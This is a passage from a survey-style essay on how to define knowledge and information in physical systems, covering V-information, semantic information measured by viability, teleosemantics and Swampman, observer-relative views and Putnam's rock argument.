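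An obvious fix is to require only that someone could use the information. In a comment on Flint's essay, John Wentworth gives a version he has found useful for economic agents. He imagines an agent that chooses an action for every possible state of the world, and he treats a lack of information as a constraint on those choices. A medieval smith who can't tell two kinds of iron apart has to treat them alike. If someone hands him a paper whose symbol depends on the kind of iron, he can treat them differently. By this standard, the chart is informative while the ship is still afloat, because it lets the captain steer differently along different coasts, even if she never does.

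In an unfinished proposal, another commenter tries to cover charts that nobody has at hand. Under this proposal, a parchment contains accessible knowledge of a coast, for a given navigator, to the extent that she can steer by the coast's shape while looking only at the parchment. If the parchment is elsewhere, it still counts if a small change, such as putting it aboard, would let her use it. The proposal also gives a sensible answer for 10,000 hours of video taken from ships. The video contains some accessible knowledge of the coast, but less than a chart does, because she can't steer by it until she has done the work of extracting the coast's shape. The commenter got stuck on the case of a navigator on the far side of the world. This coast is of no use to her, so she would use the chart only if her goals changed, which is not a small change.

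Charlie Steiner doubts that the chart can be judged on its own. He thinks people call it knowledge because they expect someone in its surroundings to be able to read it. An investigator would therefore get odd cases wrong if she examined the chart's atoms without also modelling its potential readers.

### Goals and short programs

Demski's account starts from know-how, which requires no agent, and treats information as accessible relative to a goal. Flint observed that Demski's screw, which "knows how" to fit its hole, also has mutual information with the hole. For example, screw and hole sizes vary together in a workshop where every screw lies beside its own hole. The wall-bumping kart also has know-how, since it gets around the course without a model of it. The go-kart test does not count this as knowledge, so Demski's know-how is broader than the knowledge Flint is looking for.

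Demski's account handles the three test cases fairly well. The marks in the rock don't help it meet any goal, unless an observer picks a goal to suit the marks. The recording kart's data doesn't help it drive. The chart lets the crew reach harbour in more situations, and the storm that sinks them is only one of the situations considered, so the chart can count as accessible even though it is never used. These answers depend on someone specifying the goal and the range of situations, and Flint had already asked where the goals come from.

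Thompson's measure, K(x) − K(x|r), does not depend on goals. She distinguished between a map that is physically out of reach, such as in a safe or at the bottom of the sea, and one that takes a lot of work to decode. She thought only the difficulty of decoding should affect whether a map contains knowledge, so the sunken chart still contains it. She hoped her measure would also rank a chart above sensor readings from a go-kart, because getting directions from the readings takes a longer program.

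She withdrew the proposal because it ignores running time. The memory chip stores the product of two large primes, and a program of a few lines can find the factors by trying every possible divisor. By her measure, the chip therefore has almost complete information about the factors, even though the program might not finish in the lifetime of the universe. The rock would likewise count as knowing about human affairs if some short program could reconstruct them from its atoms, however slowly. The recorder would do nearly as well as the modeller whenever a short program could turn the video into a model.

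### Information for a limited reader

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, build the limits of a reader into the measure itself. They use the fact that entropy can be defined by a prediction game. A forecaster assigns probabilities to the possible values of Y and pays a penalty of −log₂ p, where p is the probability she gave to the value that occurs. Shannon's H(Y) is the lowest average penalty that any forecaster can achieve. Xu and colleagues restrict her to a set of methods V, which they call a *predictive family*. Each method f takes some evidence x, or no evidence (∅), and returns a probability distribution over Y. They define:

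H_V(Y|X) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[x](y) for any f in V

H_V(Y|∅) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[∅](y) for any f in V

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X).

The last quantity is *V-information*, which measures how much the evidence helps a forecaster who can use only the methods in V. (If no single method reaches the lowest average, the definition uses the limit that the methods approach.) V-information is never negative because the forecaster must always be free to ignore the evidence. If V contains every possible function, V-information equals mutual information.

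The one-time pad shows how the restriction works. A reader is given the cipher bit C and the key bit B and asked to predict the message bit A. Together, B and C have one bit of mutual information with A. If her methods can use only one of the two bits, the V-information is zero, because neither bit alone helps her predict A. If someone else computes B XOR C and shows her the result, the V-information rises to one bit, although nobody has made a new observation.

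V-information can therefore grow through computation, as Flint's comparison of the recorder and the modeller requires. Xu and colleagues give the example of a text encrypted with a known public key. Anyone with unlimited computation could recover the original, so the two texts have the same mutual information with whatever one wants to predict. But a person who can only read ordinary language learns almost nothing from the encrypted version. *Data Checklist* (2024) describes such processing as making existing information more usable without adding new information, which fits the modelling vacuum cleaner well.

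Unlike mutual information, V-information can also be greater in one direction than the other. As far as anyone knows, two large primes give a reader limited to fast methods far more information about their product than the product gives about them. This asymmetry solves the memory chip problem that Thompson's measure could not.

Xu and colleagues demonstrated the difference on short videos of moving digits. In one set, the digits moved by fixed rules, so every pair of frames had the same mutual information, and it couldn't be used to recover their order. Using V-information, with a particular kind of neural network as the reader, they recovered the order of frames fewer than nine steps apart.

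The sunken chart also counts. V-information depends on the best method available to the reader, whether or not anyone uses it, so the chart has information for anyone who can read charts, even if it sinks that night. The rock has almost none for a reader with ordinary human abilities.

All these answers depend on the choice of V, which is why *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) calls V-information "observer-relative". If the reader has no limits, the rock again has all its information about human affairs. A reader that is good at analysing video may learn as much about the household from the recorder as from the modeller.

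A poor choice of V could also mislead a developer who is looking for hidden knowledge in an AI system. Xu and colleagues tested methods that process personal data so that a neural network can no longer detect a sensitive attribute, such as race or gender. These methods worked against the type of network they were designed for, but other types could still extract the attribute. Similarly, a developer who finds nothing usable in the system's internals may have used a tool that can extract less from them than the system itself can.

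*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proposes another measure for observers with limited computing power. It is meant to capture the structure that such an observer can learn from data, and it leaves out whatever looks random to that observer, such as the output of a pseudorandom number generator. Flint asked Chris Leong why a statement of the laws of physics gives power to whoever receives it and a random string doesn't, when both may require long programs to print. Learnable structure is plausibly part of the answer, but the amount again depends on the observer.

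For Flint's purpose, the natural choice is to let V contain only what the system's own processes can compute. V-information then measures *accessible information*. No process in the rock reads the marks and makes predictions from them, so its V contains only fixed guesses. Its accessible information is therefore zero, which is the result Flint wants, and for the right reason.

The recording kart is harder to classify. If V contains only the programs the kart is running, the kart's data is inaccessible, because the steering program never reads the hard drive. If V contains every program the kart's computer could run, the data may be highly accessible, since one of those programs might analyse the images and plan the next turn. Flint's worry about an AI system that has not yet used what it knows is a reason to include more than the programs now running. But if V includes too much, every recorder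 with a good enough processor counts as a modeller. Where to draw the line depends on how much a system may change before it counts as a different system, which none of these measures specifies.

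## The view that information needs a function

A system may be able to extract information it has no use for. Suppose the recording kart's computer could work out both the shape of the next turn and the colour of the fence from its video. Both would be accessible, but only the shape could help the kart get round the course. On the function view, information must have a function of this kind, though supporters disagree about where the function comes from. Some count a correlation as information if it helps the system stay in existence. Others say that a state is about whatever selection or design shaped it to reflect.

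### Measuring what a system needs to know

In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* (2018), Kolchinsky and Wolpert define *semantic information* as the correlation between a system and its environment that the system needs to keep itself in existence. They wanted a definition that applies to any physical system, whether a rock or a bacterium. For example, an animal might have 1,001 bits of information about its surroundings, where one bit is about which of two places has food and the other 1,000 make no difference to its survival. The mutual information is then 1,001 bits, but the semantic information is one bit.

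Finding that one bit takes an experiment, or at least an imaginary one. The investigator divides the world into a system X and an environment Y, and chooses a later time τ at which to check on the system. She also needs a joint distribution p(x₀, y₀), which gives the probability of each pair of starting states. For example, animals that remember food on the left may usually live where the food is on the left. She lets the system and the environment interact until τ and then measures the system's *viability*, for which Kolchinsky and Wolpert use negative entropy:

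viability = −H(X_τ).

They chose entropy because there are far more ways of being dead than alive. They cite an estimate that only about one in 2 to the power of 46 million arrangements of the atoms in an *E. coli* bacterium is a living bacterium. If a system's state at τ could be almost anything, the system is very unlikely to be alive then.

The investigator then starts again, but gives each system a random partner from the same collection of environments:

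p(x₀, y₀) becomes p(x₀) p(y₀).

This destroys the correlation and changes nothing else. The *value of information* is the viability that the system loses:

value = viability (actual) − viability (scrambled).

A full scramble reveals whether any of the correlation mattered, but not which part. Kolchinsky and Wolpert therefore also consider partial scrambles, in which the system can no longer tell certain states of the environment apart. A function φ puts the environment's states into groups, and the system keeps only its information about the group:

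p̂(x₀ | y₀) = p(x₀ | φ(y₀)).

Some of these scrambles leave viability unchanged. The system's semantic information is the mutual information that remains after the most destructive of them.

### An agent looking for food

In an example from Kolchinsky and Wolpert, food is equally likely to be at any of five locations in a row. An agent starts at the middle location, and its memory contains a target that matches the food's location. It moves towards the target, eats if it comes within one location of the food, and dies if it goes too long without eating. Its mutual information with the environment is log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits.

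The agent doesn't need all of this. It can already reach food at locations 2, 3 and 4 from where it starts, so confusing these three does it no harm. It only needs to know whether the food is at location 1, at location 5 or somewhere in between:

⅕ log₂ 5 + ⅗ log₂ (5/3) + ⅕ log₂ 5 ≈ 1.37 bits.

About 60% of the agent's information is therefore semantic. Here is how this grouping compares with some others, if we ignore the small chance that the food spoils:

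| Groups of locations the agent can tell apart | Information left | Chance of starving |
|---|---|---|
| 1 / 2 / 3 / 4 / 5 | 2.32 bits | 0% |
| 1 / 2, 3, 4 / 5 | 1.37 bits | 0% |
| 1, 2 / 3, 4, 5 | 0.97 bits | about 7% |
| No groups | 0 bits | 24% |

The figure is 24% because the food is at one of the ends two times in five, and when it is, a random target keeps the agent out of reach of it three times in five. Death greatly reduces viability in this model because the dead state has an entropy of 100 bits. Kolchinsky and Wolpert calculate that the information adds about 22.1 bits of viability, or 9.5 times the 2.32 bits of information that the agent has.

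They make this comparison because acquiring information takes energy, which the system could otherwise have used to lower its own entropy. The information can bring in far more energy than it took to acquire. Suppose a hamburger containing a million joules of energy is in one of two places, and there is time to visit only one. Knowing which one gains the system half a million joules on average, while acquiring that bit at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

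In another version of the model, the agent moves away from its target. It still has 1.37 bits of semantic information, because that much still affects its survival, but the value of the information is now −13.7 bits. The agent would do better if someone scrambled the information. Kolchinsky and Wolpert think that negative values like this allow a system to misrepresent the world. But this agent's target is exactly where the food is, so its information is accurate and its mistake is in how it uses it. A false belief can also keep someone alive, for example by making her go home on the day of an avalanche.

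### Rocks, hurricanes and birds

Swapping rocks between fields scrambles the information each rock has about its environment. A year later, the rocks are about as likely to have crumbled into dust as they would have been in their original fields, so Kolchinsky and Wolpert conclude that the value of information is very low for a rock. It is also very low for a hurricane over an hour. A hurricane depends on a constant flow of energy from warm ocean to cold air, but it does just as well over another patch of warm ocean. Information is more valuable to birds that have hidden food for the year, because if someone moves them to random places, they can't find their food and more of them die.

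The measure is also zero for the rock in orbit, which is sensible. However closely its marks match human affairs, the rock would last just as long with another rock's marks.

An investigator can apply the measure without first finding a sensor, a memory or a brain, so it suits Flint's question about the sealed container. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that she could also use it to find agents, by trying many ways of dividing the container into a system and an environment, over many timescales, and looking for those with the most semantic information. They leave this for future work. The approach would avoid the circularity that worried Flint, because it doesn't start with a notion of an agent.

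It would miss some of the knowledge that Flint wants to detect, though. If a storm is certain to sink the ship, the crew will drown with or without the chart, so the chart contains no semantic information. A robot vacuum cleaner's model of human psychology contains none either, unless the model helps the machine survive, perhaps by making its owner less likely to throw it out.

Some later work broadens the measure. *On Drug Delivery System Parameter Optimisation via Semantic Information Theory* (2025) also counts information that a system needs to achieve a goal, but this again raises the question of where goals come from. *Causal Leverage Density* (2024) considers survival too specific and looks for any change in the system's later path when someone scrambles its information. By this measure the rock might qualify again, since rearranging the marks in its atoms also very slightly changes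 what those atoms do next.

### Simulated foragers and bacteria

Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, applied the measure to a simulated animal that has to keep finding food. The animal moves across a square at a constant speed, using up fuel. It can detect food within a distance R and collect it within a shorter distance r. When it detects food, it turns towards the food and keeps going until it collects some.

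The food-seeking agent had its information from the start, but this forager picks it up along the way. Kolchinsky and Wolpert measure such information by *transfer entropy*,

I(Y_t ; X_{t+1} | X_t),

which is how much the environment's present state helps to predict the system's next state, for someone who already knows the system's present state. Sowinski and colleagues scrambled it by adding a random error to the direction in which the forager turned. They ran 10,000 simulations at each of 200 levels of error, and used the average lifetime as the measure of viability.

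Small errors made almost no difference, but lifetimes fell sharply once the error passed a critical level. This level depends on geometry. Suppose that the forager can detect food twice as far away as it can collect it. Even if the food is at the edge of its range, it will pass close enough as long as its heading is off by no more than 30 degrees. It therefore has to pick out a 60-degree arc from a full circle, which is one part in six and takes log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits. The general formula for this threshold is

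log₂ (π / arcsin(r/R)).

Sowinski and colleagues found the threshold at all six speeds they tried and with four search strategies, including a random walk. But good information helps the forager much less where food is plentiful. If the forager finds, on average, more than one item of food for each item's worth of fuel it burns, it is practically immortal even when its sensor is useless.

The simulations also reveal a difficulty in the original definition. Kolchinsky and Wolpert count all the information that a system needs for its viability to stay exactly the same. But even below the critical level, errors shortened lifetimes very slightly, because a forager that sets off a few degrees wrong has to travel further. Taken literally, the definition would therefore include every bit that the forager's sensor provides, and a perfect sensor provides infinitely many, since it specifies a direction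 exactly. Sowinski and colleagues sensibly use the threshold instead, but then someone has to decide how small a loss to ignore.

*Semantic Information in MC* (Brand, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses an established model of how bacteria find food. The bacterium lives on a grid and counts the nutrients in its own cell and the neighbouring ones. If it finds some and the count hasn't fallen, it keeps going straight. Otherwise, it moves in a random direction. It loses a twentieth of its full weight at each step, regains a fifth with each meal, and dies when its weight reaches zero. The source of the nutrients also moves around. The paper found that the amount of information the bacterium could use to improve its chances of survival depended heavily on its environment.

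These results all come from simulations. *The Physics of Life* (2025) discusses possible experiments with flow reactors, synthetic cells and small non-living particles that can process information.

### Choosing what counts as survival

Sowinski and colleagues describe viability as "endogenously defined", unlike goals that a scientist assigns from outside. Kolchinsky and Wolpert more cautiously say that the scientist chooses the viability function, and they acknowledge that negative entropy has disadvantages as a measure of viability. For instance, humans and rhinoceroses both have low entropy, so a person who turned into a rhinoceros could count as having survived. The scientist could instead use the probability that the system is in a state where it can maintain itself, but she would have to know which states those are, and nobody can list them even for a bacterium.

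They argue that viability is still less arbitrary than an ordinary goal, because every physical system is viable to some degree and must continue to exist to achieve almost any goal. This explains why survival is a good general-purpose standard. It doesn't show that survival matters to the system itself, and it presumably doesn't matter to a rock.

### Information between the parts of a system

The measure concerns a system's information about its environment, so it doesn't directly apply to the rock's information about itself. To scramble information, an investigator needs two things that she can pair differently, and she can't pair a rock with another rock's state without changing its own state.

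Kolchinsky and Wolpert briefly propose an "internal" version that would measure how the mutual information between a system's own parts affects its viability. They have in mind processes such as homeostasis, by which an organism keeps its internal conditions stable. For example, a mammal's brain uses signals about body temperature to control sweating and shivering. If an investigator swapped these signals between animals, some overheated ones would shiver and die. So the correlation between the brain's state and the body's temperature is semantic information, and it's reasonable to say that the animal has information about itself.

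Even a rock could pass this test easily. Its left and right halves are correlated because their surfaces match exactly where they meet. If the investigator pairs left halves with right halves from other rocks, the pieces won't fit and will come apart. On a literal reading of the test, a rock has plenty of internal semantic information.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert mention a related problem with their main measure, which is that scrambling a system and its environment may add or remove a lot of energy when the two interact strongly. They suggest looking for interventions that avoid this. An internal measure would need this restriction even more. Rerouting a temperature signal takes very little energy, but swapping the halves of rocks means breaking the bonds that hold them together.

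### Meaning as the result of optimization

Teleosemantics is a family of philosophical theories that explain what a state is about by its purpose. In Demski's version (*Teleosemantics!*, 2023), a symbol means whatever some process has optimized it to reflect accurately.

He had been puzzled by the common comparison between beliefs and maps. A map seems to get its meaning from the people who draw and read it, but they can give it meaning only because they already have beliefs, so the comparison explains beliefs with more beliefs. He also doesn't think a good fit between map and territory is enough, because many things fit each other by accident. He wanted something more like a map that draws itself, so that the explanation includes whatever produces the meaning.

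This is a considerable change from Demski's 2021 proposal, which counted mutual information with something as knowledge of it. Under the new view, a tree still has information about past rainfall, but its rings aren't about rainfall unless some process optimized them to reflect it. However, Demski thinks raw information may be what matters when researchers try to find out what an AI system knows but isn't reporting.

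### Direction and error

Mutual information can't be the same thing as aboutness, because mutual information is symmetric and aboutness isn't. A coast has as much information about a chart as the chart has about the coast, but only the chart is about the other. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026) points out that mutual information can also come from a shared cause. For example, two copies of a newspaper match almost perfectly because they were printed from the same source, though neither is about the other.

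Kolchinsky and Wolpert get an asymmetric measure by asking which system's existence the correlation helps to maintain. A bacterium and the nutrients around it are correlated, but only the bacterium needs that correlation. Demski instead asks which of the two correlated things the optimization changes. A mapmaker could in principle improve the fit between chart and coast by moving the coast, but she redraws the chart, so the chart is about the coast.

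He admits that optimizing fit in one direction may be a complicated idea, and it has awkward consequences. A builder changes a house until it matches the blueprint, which seems to make the house a representation of the blueprint. One could reply that the builder matches the blueprint only as a means of producing somewhere to live. But mapmakers usually have further aims too, such as keeping ships off the rocks.

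The theory does better with false beliefs. Demski imagines a blindfolded woman in Paris who thinks she is in London and has a detailed but entirely wrong mental picture of her surroundings. If beliefs were about whatever they fitted best, it would be hard to explain why this picture is about her surroundings. Her many accurate beliefs from earlier years might settle what her present beliefs are about, but Demski doubts that this would always work, and he doesn't want the meaning of one belief to depend on all the others. On his account, the picture is about her surroundings because her mind has optimized it to reflect them, and it is false because it doesn't match them.

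Similarly, a thermostat whose contact sticks closed in a warm room misrepresents the room as cold, because an engineer designed the contact to close when the room is cold. The definitions based on correlation can't explain this error without an added standard of correctness.

Lies are harder for this view to explain, because a liar isn't trying to make her words match the facts. *Teleosemantics & Swampman* (Demski, 2025) gives the example of someone who says that the sun is green today. The sentence still has its ordinary meaning, which Demski attributes to a process that involves the whole society. People correct each other's misuse of words and disapprove of lying, and this keeps the words tied to what they are supposed to reflect.

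The theory gives good answers in two of Flint's examples. The marks on the computer's case aren't about anything, because no process optimized them to match the object. The chart is about the coast even if the ship sinks that night, because the crew drew it to match the coast. But the theory doesn't explain why a vacuum cleaner with a model of human psychology is more worrying than one with a month of video, since the camera was also designed to reflect the household accurately.

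### Producers and consumers

Philosophers first developed teleosemantics with biology in mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that most versions define a trait's function as what natural selection favoured it for doing. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped our ancestors survive. So a heart's function is to pump, and a heart that can't pump is malfunctioning.

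Ruth Millikan, who helped introduce the approach, focuses on the *consumer* of a signal, which is whatever uses it. When a beaver slaps its tail on the water, the splash is a signal, and the beavers that dive for cover are its consumers. In the past, diving helped them only when there was danger, so the splash means that there is danger.

Other cases are harder. A frog snaps at anything small, dark and moving. Millikan thinks the visual state that triggers the snap means "frog food", because snapping fed the frog's ancestors only when food was there. Karen Neander thinks it means something more like "small, dark, moving thing", because a frog's eyes can't detect nutrients. If an experimenter flicks a lead pellet past the frog, the frog mistakes it for food on Millikan's account but sees it correctly on Neander's. Millikan and Neander could agree about how the frog evolved and still disagree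 about this.

Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) gives correlation a larger role. Shea focuses on correlations that a system can exploit and that help explain how it performs its tasks. A system's tasks can come from natural selection, learning with feedback, or what helps the organism persist, so his theory draws on both kinds of function.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert decided against teleosemantics because it usually applies only to products of natural selection, which rules out newly made synthetic organisms, and because it makes meaning depend on the past. Demski avoids the first problem by allowing other kinds of optimization. In his account, evolution optimized humans, a human optimized a training algorithm, and the algorithm optimized a language model. His theory may still make meaning depend on the past.

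### Swampman and the message in the gas

In 1987, the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined particles in a swamp coming together by chance to form an exact physical copy of him. This "Swampman" would talk so much like Davidson that his friends wouldn't notice the difference. But no evolution, learning or design produced Swampman, so if meaning depends on a history of selection, his thoughts aren't about anything, which many people find hard to believe.

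Demski had written that his version of teleosemantics could still give Swampman's thoughts a meaning, but a commenter, James Diacoumis, objected that those thoughts had never actually been optimized. In his reply, *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, Demski separates two senses of "optimized". Something is *historically optimized* if an actual process optimized it. It is *structurally optimized* if assuming that it serves some purpose lets one predict many of its features, much as assuming that a chess grandmaster wants to win lets one predict her moves. Swampman's brain is structurally optimized to match the world, but not historically.

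Demski compares Swampman with a cloud of gas. The universe contains so much gas, constantly rearranging, that somewhere, at some moment, its particles will spell out "1+1=2". If structural optimization is enough for meaning, then this pattern has a meaning, as Swampman's thoughts do. Demski thinks that a theory has to be able to consider one patch of gas at one moment, even if gas in general is best described as random, and that assuming this patch contains a message predicts it very well. He isn't sure, and adds that the context may matter.

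The structural approach also has the advantage of not needing a special starting point for purposes. On a historical theory, a hammer gets its purpose from its maker, whose purposes come from something else, so the theory has to explain where purposes begin. On the structural approach, processes that somewhat resemble optimization can arise by chance and then select for better ones.

The historical approach gives the more plausible answer about the gas, but it implies that Swampman's first thoughts aren't about anything. Demski considers several ways to make this more acceptable. The philosopher David Papineau compares teleosemantics to the discovery that water is H₂O. A story about some other liquid that behaves like water wouldn't refute that discovery. Another option is to say that whoever invented Swampman did the optimizing. As a commenter notes, nearly all randomly assembled English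 speakers would report nonsense, so choosing a coherent one is a kind of selection.

Demski takes more seriously the suggestion that Swampman's thoughts acquire a meaning as soon as he looks around, because his brain starts adjusting them to fit what he sees. The gas drifts apart before anything like this can happen. This argument is convincing for Swampman's thoughts about the swamp, but less so for his thoughts about Paris, which his brain has never checked against Paris. Demski regards the two approaches as alternatives to choose between, and warns that there are many other notions of optimization.

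In reply, Diacoumis proposed that a state has meaning if one mechanism produces it and another uses it, whatever their history. In a frog, the visual system produces the state and the system that moves the tongue uses it. Swampman has mechanisms like these, but the gas doesn't. If a passer-by reads the message, the meaning comes from mechanisms in her head.

This gives the answer that most people want in both cases, but Diacoumis has doubts about it. It comes close to making meaning depend only on what is inside the system, which many philosophers reject. Several mechanisms may use the same state, and without a history it's unclear which one determines the state's meaning. It's also difficult to say when a state is false, because if a mechanism's role is just what it does now, a broken mechanism isn't failing to do anything. A history of selection solves this by establishing what the mechanism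 is supposed to do.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure also distinguishes the gas from Swampman without using their history. Scrambling the gas's correlation with its surroundings wouldn't change how long the gas lasts. Swampman formed by chance, so he has no reliable correlation with his surroundings at first, but he soon gains some by looking for dry ground, which helps keep him alive.

### A rock, a thermostat and DNA

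An ordinary rock has almost no semantic information about its environment, and no process optimized it to reflect anything, including itself. A process that optimizes a representation favours versions that match their subject more closely. A rock can't match itself badly, so such a process would have nothing to select between. If someone carves "London 12 miles" into a rock, the carving means something, and it can become false if somebody moves the rock.

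How much semantic information a thermostat has depends on where the investigator draws the system's boundary. If she counts only the device on the wall and scrambles the link between its contact and the room's temperature, the device lasts about as long as before, so its semantic information is close to zero. If she counts the whole house, the same scrambling may leave the heating off in a hard winter, so that the pipes freeze and burst. The same correlation is then semantic information about the weather. On Demski's theory, the closed contact means that the room is cold, wherever she draws the boundary.

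The boundary matters for DNA as well. If someone swapped newborn arctic foxes with newborn desert foxes, more of both would die, so the correlation between a fox's genes and its climate has value. But a strand of the same DNA in a test tube lasts equally long whichever climate the fox came from.

The implications of the theory of optimization are less clear. Natural selection preserved the genes for thick fur because they suited a cold climate, so perhaps they are about the cold. But selection favoured them for building fur, which isn't obviously the same as reflecting the climate. Millikan's approach offers one way to connect the two. The fox's cells use the genes to build fur, and thick fur helped its ancestors only where winters were cold, so the genes could mean that winters are cold. Arctic foxes in a warming climate would then have inherited genes that misrepresent their winters.

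## The view that information belongs to an observer's description

How much semantic information a thermostat has depends on whether the investigator counts the house as part of it. Under the other definitions, she also has to make choices, such as which worlds count as possible and how finely to measure. On the observer view, no better definition will remove these choices, because information belongs to someone's description of a system and not to the system alone.

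### Choosing the probabilities and the variables

An investigator has to choose a set of variables and a probability distribution over them before she can calculate mutual information. If she thinks the left switch is as likely to be up as down, she can learn one bit about it from the peg that copies it. If she thinks it is up nine times in ten, she can expect to learn only about 0.47 bits. A colleague who has just put the switch up learns nothing about it from the peg. The two can still agree about how the linkage works. She could use frequencies from repeated runs instead of her opinions, but those frequencies depend on what she varies.

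The amount of mutual information also depends on which variables we choose. Suppose someone bolts the two switches together, so that they are either both up or both down, with equal probability. If we describe them by the variables "left" and "right", there is one bit of mutual information. If we use "left" and "whether they match", there is none, because the switches always match. Both pairs of variables completely specify the state of the switches.

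A good reason to prefer the ordinary description is that the left and right switches are separate objects in separate places, while "whether they match" has no location. Flint relies on something similar when he asks about regions of a container, but someone still has to draw the boundaries of the region. Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, gives the example of a gas in two connected chambers. A "demon" opens the door between them only for molecules moving from right to left, so all the gas ends up on the left. An observer who ignores the demon finds that the entropy of the gas falls, and can describe the gas as wanting to shrink. If she includes the demon and its memory, the entropy stays the same, because the details of where each molecule started have moved from the gas to the memory. Samengo adds that a complete description of every particle in the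 universe would leave no entropy.

### Frames of interpretation

Demski argues in *Teleosemantics!* that the match between a map and its territory depends on the people who use the map. If the match is probabilistic, it requires a viewpoint to supply the probabilities. If the match consists of parts of the map lining up with parts of the world, dividing the world into those parts requires a perspective. This is compatible with his earlier proposal, which counted every physical object as a possible observer. But a rock has no expectations, so someone else has to supply the probabilities for its viewpoint.

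Chris Leong takes a similar position in the comments on Flint's opening essay. He says that whether stored marks contain knowledge depends in practice on the *interpretative frames*, or ways of reading the marks, available around them. One frame can also imitate another, as when someone trying to read a secret message tests one code after another. He doubts that knowledge can be defined well without mentioning goals, because the importance of a fact varies so much with the goal and the context.

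Charlie Steiner concludes more generally that knowledge is part of a model we use when we treat a system as something like an agent, and that how to apply the model depends on both the system's context and our own perspective. The owner of the robot vacuum cleaner could still usefully ask whether she predicts the machine better by treating it as something that understands people. But the answer would be about which model works for her, and Flint wants a physical fact about the machine.

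### What the word "information" refers to

Timpson (2004), in *Quantum Information Theory and the Foundations of Quantum Mechanics*, argues that "information", like "truth", is an abstract noun, so it doesn't name a thing or substance with a location. He explains it through the verb "inform", which means to bring someone to know something she didn't already know. Lombardi (2016) calls this a deflationary view of information.

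Timpson distinguishes possessing information, which means knowing something, from containing it. People possess information, while books and filing cabinets contain it. Something can contain information because it stores sentences, which get their meaning from people who use the language. It can also contain information because it is correlated with something else, so that someone could use it to learn about that thing. Tree rings, for example, contain information about past winters. Shannon's theory can measure the correlation, but in Timpson's view it can't explain why the correlation counts as information. To explain that, we have to add that the correlation lets us learn about past winters. Dretske defined knowledge in terms of information, whereas Timpson explains information in terms of knowledge.

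He applies this to the brain. Cells in the visual cortex respond in regular patterns to what a person sees, so a neurophysiologist who knows them can work out what the person was looking at. The brain itself doesn't draw this conclusion. It contains visual information only in the way a tree contains information about winters. If we say that we see because something in the brain reads this information, we are imagining a little person inside the head, and we then have to explain how the little person sees. Philosophers call this mistake the *homunculus fallacy*.

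On this account, the orbiting rock contains information about human affairs if someone could use the rock to learn about them, but it doesn't possess any. This seems right, but the grammar of "information" doesn't settle Flint's question, because he can ask what a region knows without using that word. Timpson finds it plausible that knowing something is an ability, so we might find out what a region knows by examining what it can do. But he also doubts that physics alone can account for people, language and meaning. If it can't, there may be no physical fact of the kind Flint is looking for.

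### Reading any program into a rock

If information depends on interpretation, it matters how freely an observer may interpret. In 1988, the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary object carries out every computation of a certain simple kind. John Searle argued similarly, but in less detail, that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, and that a big enough wall would run any program, including the brain's. Both used these arguments against the view that having a mind is a matter of running the right program, because that view would then imply that rocks have minds.

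In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) describes Putnam's construction, which uses a program that alternates between two states, A and B, and a rock observed from 12:00 to 12:07. Outside radiation keeps changing the rock slightly, so it is never in exactly the same total state twice. Putnam groups the rock's states by minute and labels the groups s₁ to s₇. He then defines state a as "s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇" and state b as "s₂, s₄ or s₆".

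| Minute beginning | 12:00 | 12:01 | 12:02 | 12:03 | 12:04 | 12:05 | 12:06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the rock does | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ | s₅ | s₆ | s₇ |
| Putnam's name for it | a | b | a | b | a | b | a |
| State of the program | A | B | A | B | A | B | A |

The rock has now gone through the same sequence as the program. Putnam can do this with any program that takes no input by giving the same name to every minute in which the program should be in the same state.

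Chalmers objects that the rock went from a to b only because of what happened around it that day, whereas a real implementation of the program would go from A to B in other circumstances too. With a little more radiation at 12:01, the rock might have entered a state that Putnam never named. Programs also specify steps that may not run on a particular occasion, such as a word processor's instructions for printing, but Putnam named only states that the rock actually entered. Chalmers doesn't object that a and b are unnatural states, because he sees no objective distinction between natural and unnatural states that would settle the matter.

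Chalmers shows that an object needs only a clock and a dial to meet these requirements. A clock is a part that reliably goes through a sequence of states, and a dial is a part that stays in whatever state it is put in. Marks on a rock could serve as a dial. An observer can match the program's actual run to the clock's sequence with the dial in position 1, and runs from other starting states to the same sequence with the dial in positions 2, 3 and so on. Such an object implements every program of this kind, including the steps that don't occur in the actual run. Chalmers therefore develops a stricter account for a more suitable class of programs, under which few systems implement any given program.

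Putnam also applies a version of his argument to programs with inputs and outputs. *Computation, Implementation, Cognition* explains that, on this version, anything that gives the right outputs runs every program that could have produced them. Two machines that behave alike would then be running all the same programs, however differently they work inside. Bishop's reply to Chalmers, *Counterfactuals cannot count* (2002), defends the weaker claim that over a limited period every open system goes through the sequence of states that a program goes through on one run. Chalmers grants that Putnam's construction achieves this, but denies that it is enough to implement the program.

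*Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* objects more simply that a list of whole numbers would "run" any program in the same way, if we match each step to the next number. The matching has to list every step of the computation, so the numbers contribute nothing to it. The essay suggests checking instead whether a system reduces the computational complexity of the user's task. A calculator passes this test because its user no longer has to do the multiplication, and a rock fails because she still has to do all of it.

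An observer's freedom to interpret a system's states however she likes is mainly a problem for claims about what the states mean. With the right code, she could read a rock as an accurate chart of any coast, but she would need to know the coast to write the code. This freedom is less of a problem for mutual information, because renaming the rock's states can't make them vary with the weather in Paris if they didn't already.

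### Interpretation maps

In *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021) allow an observer to attribute beliefs to a system's states only if those beliefs change as a rational person's would. The system is a *machine*, meaning anything with a set of states, a set of possible inputs, and a rule for how its next state depends on its present state and the input. The rule may involve chance.

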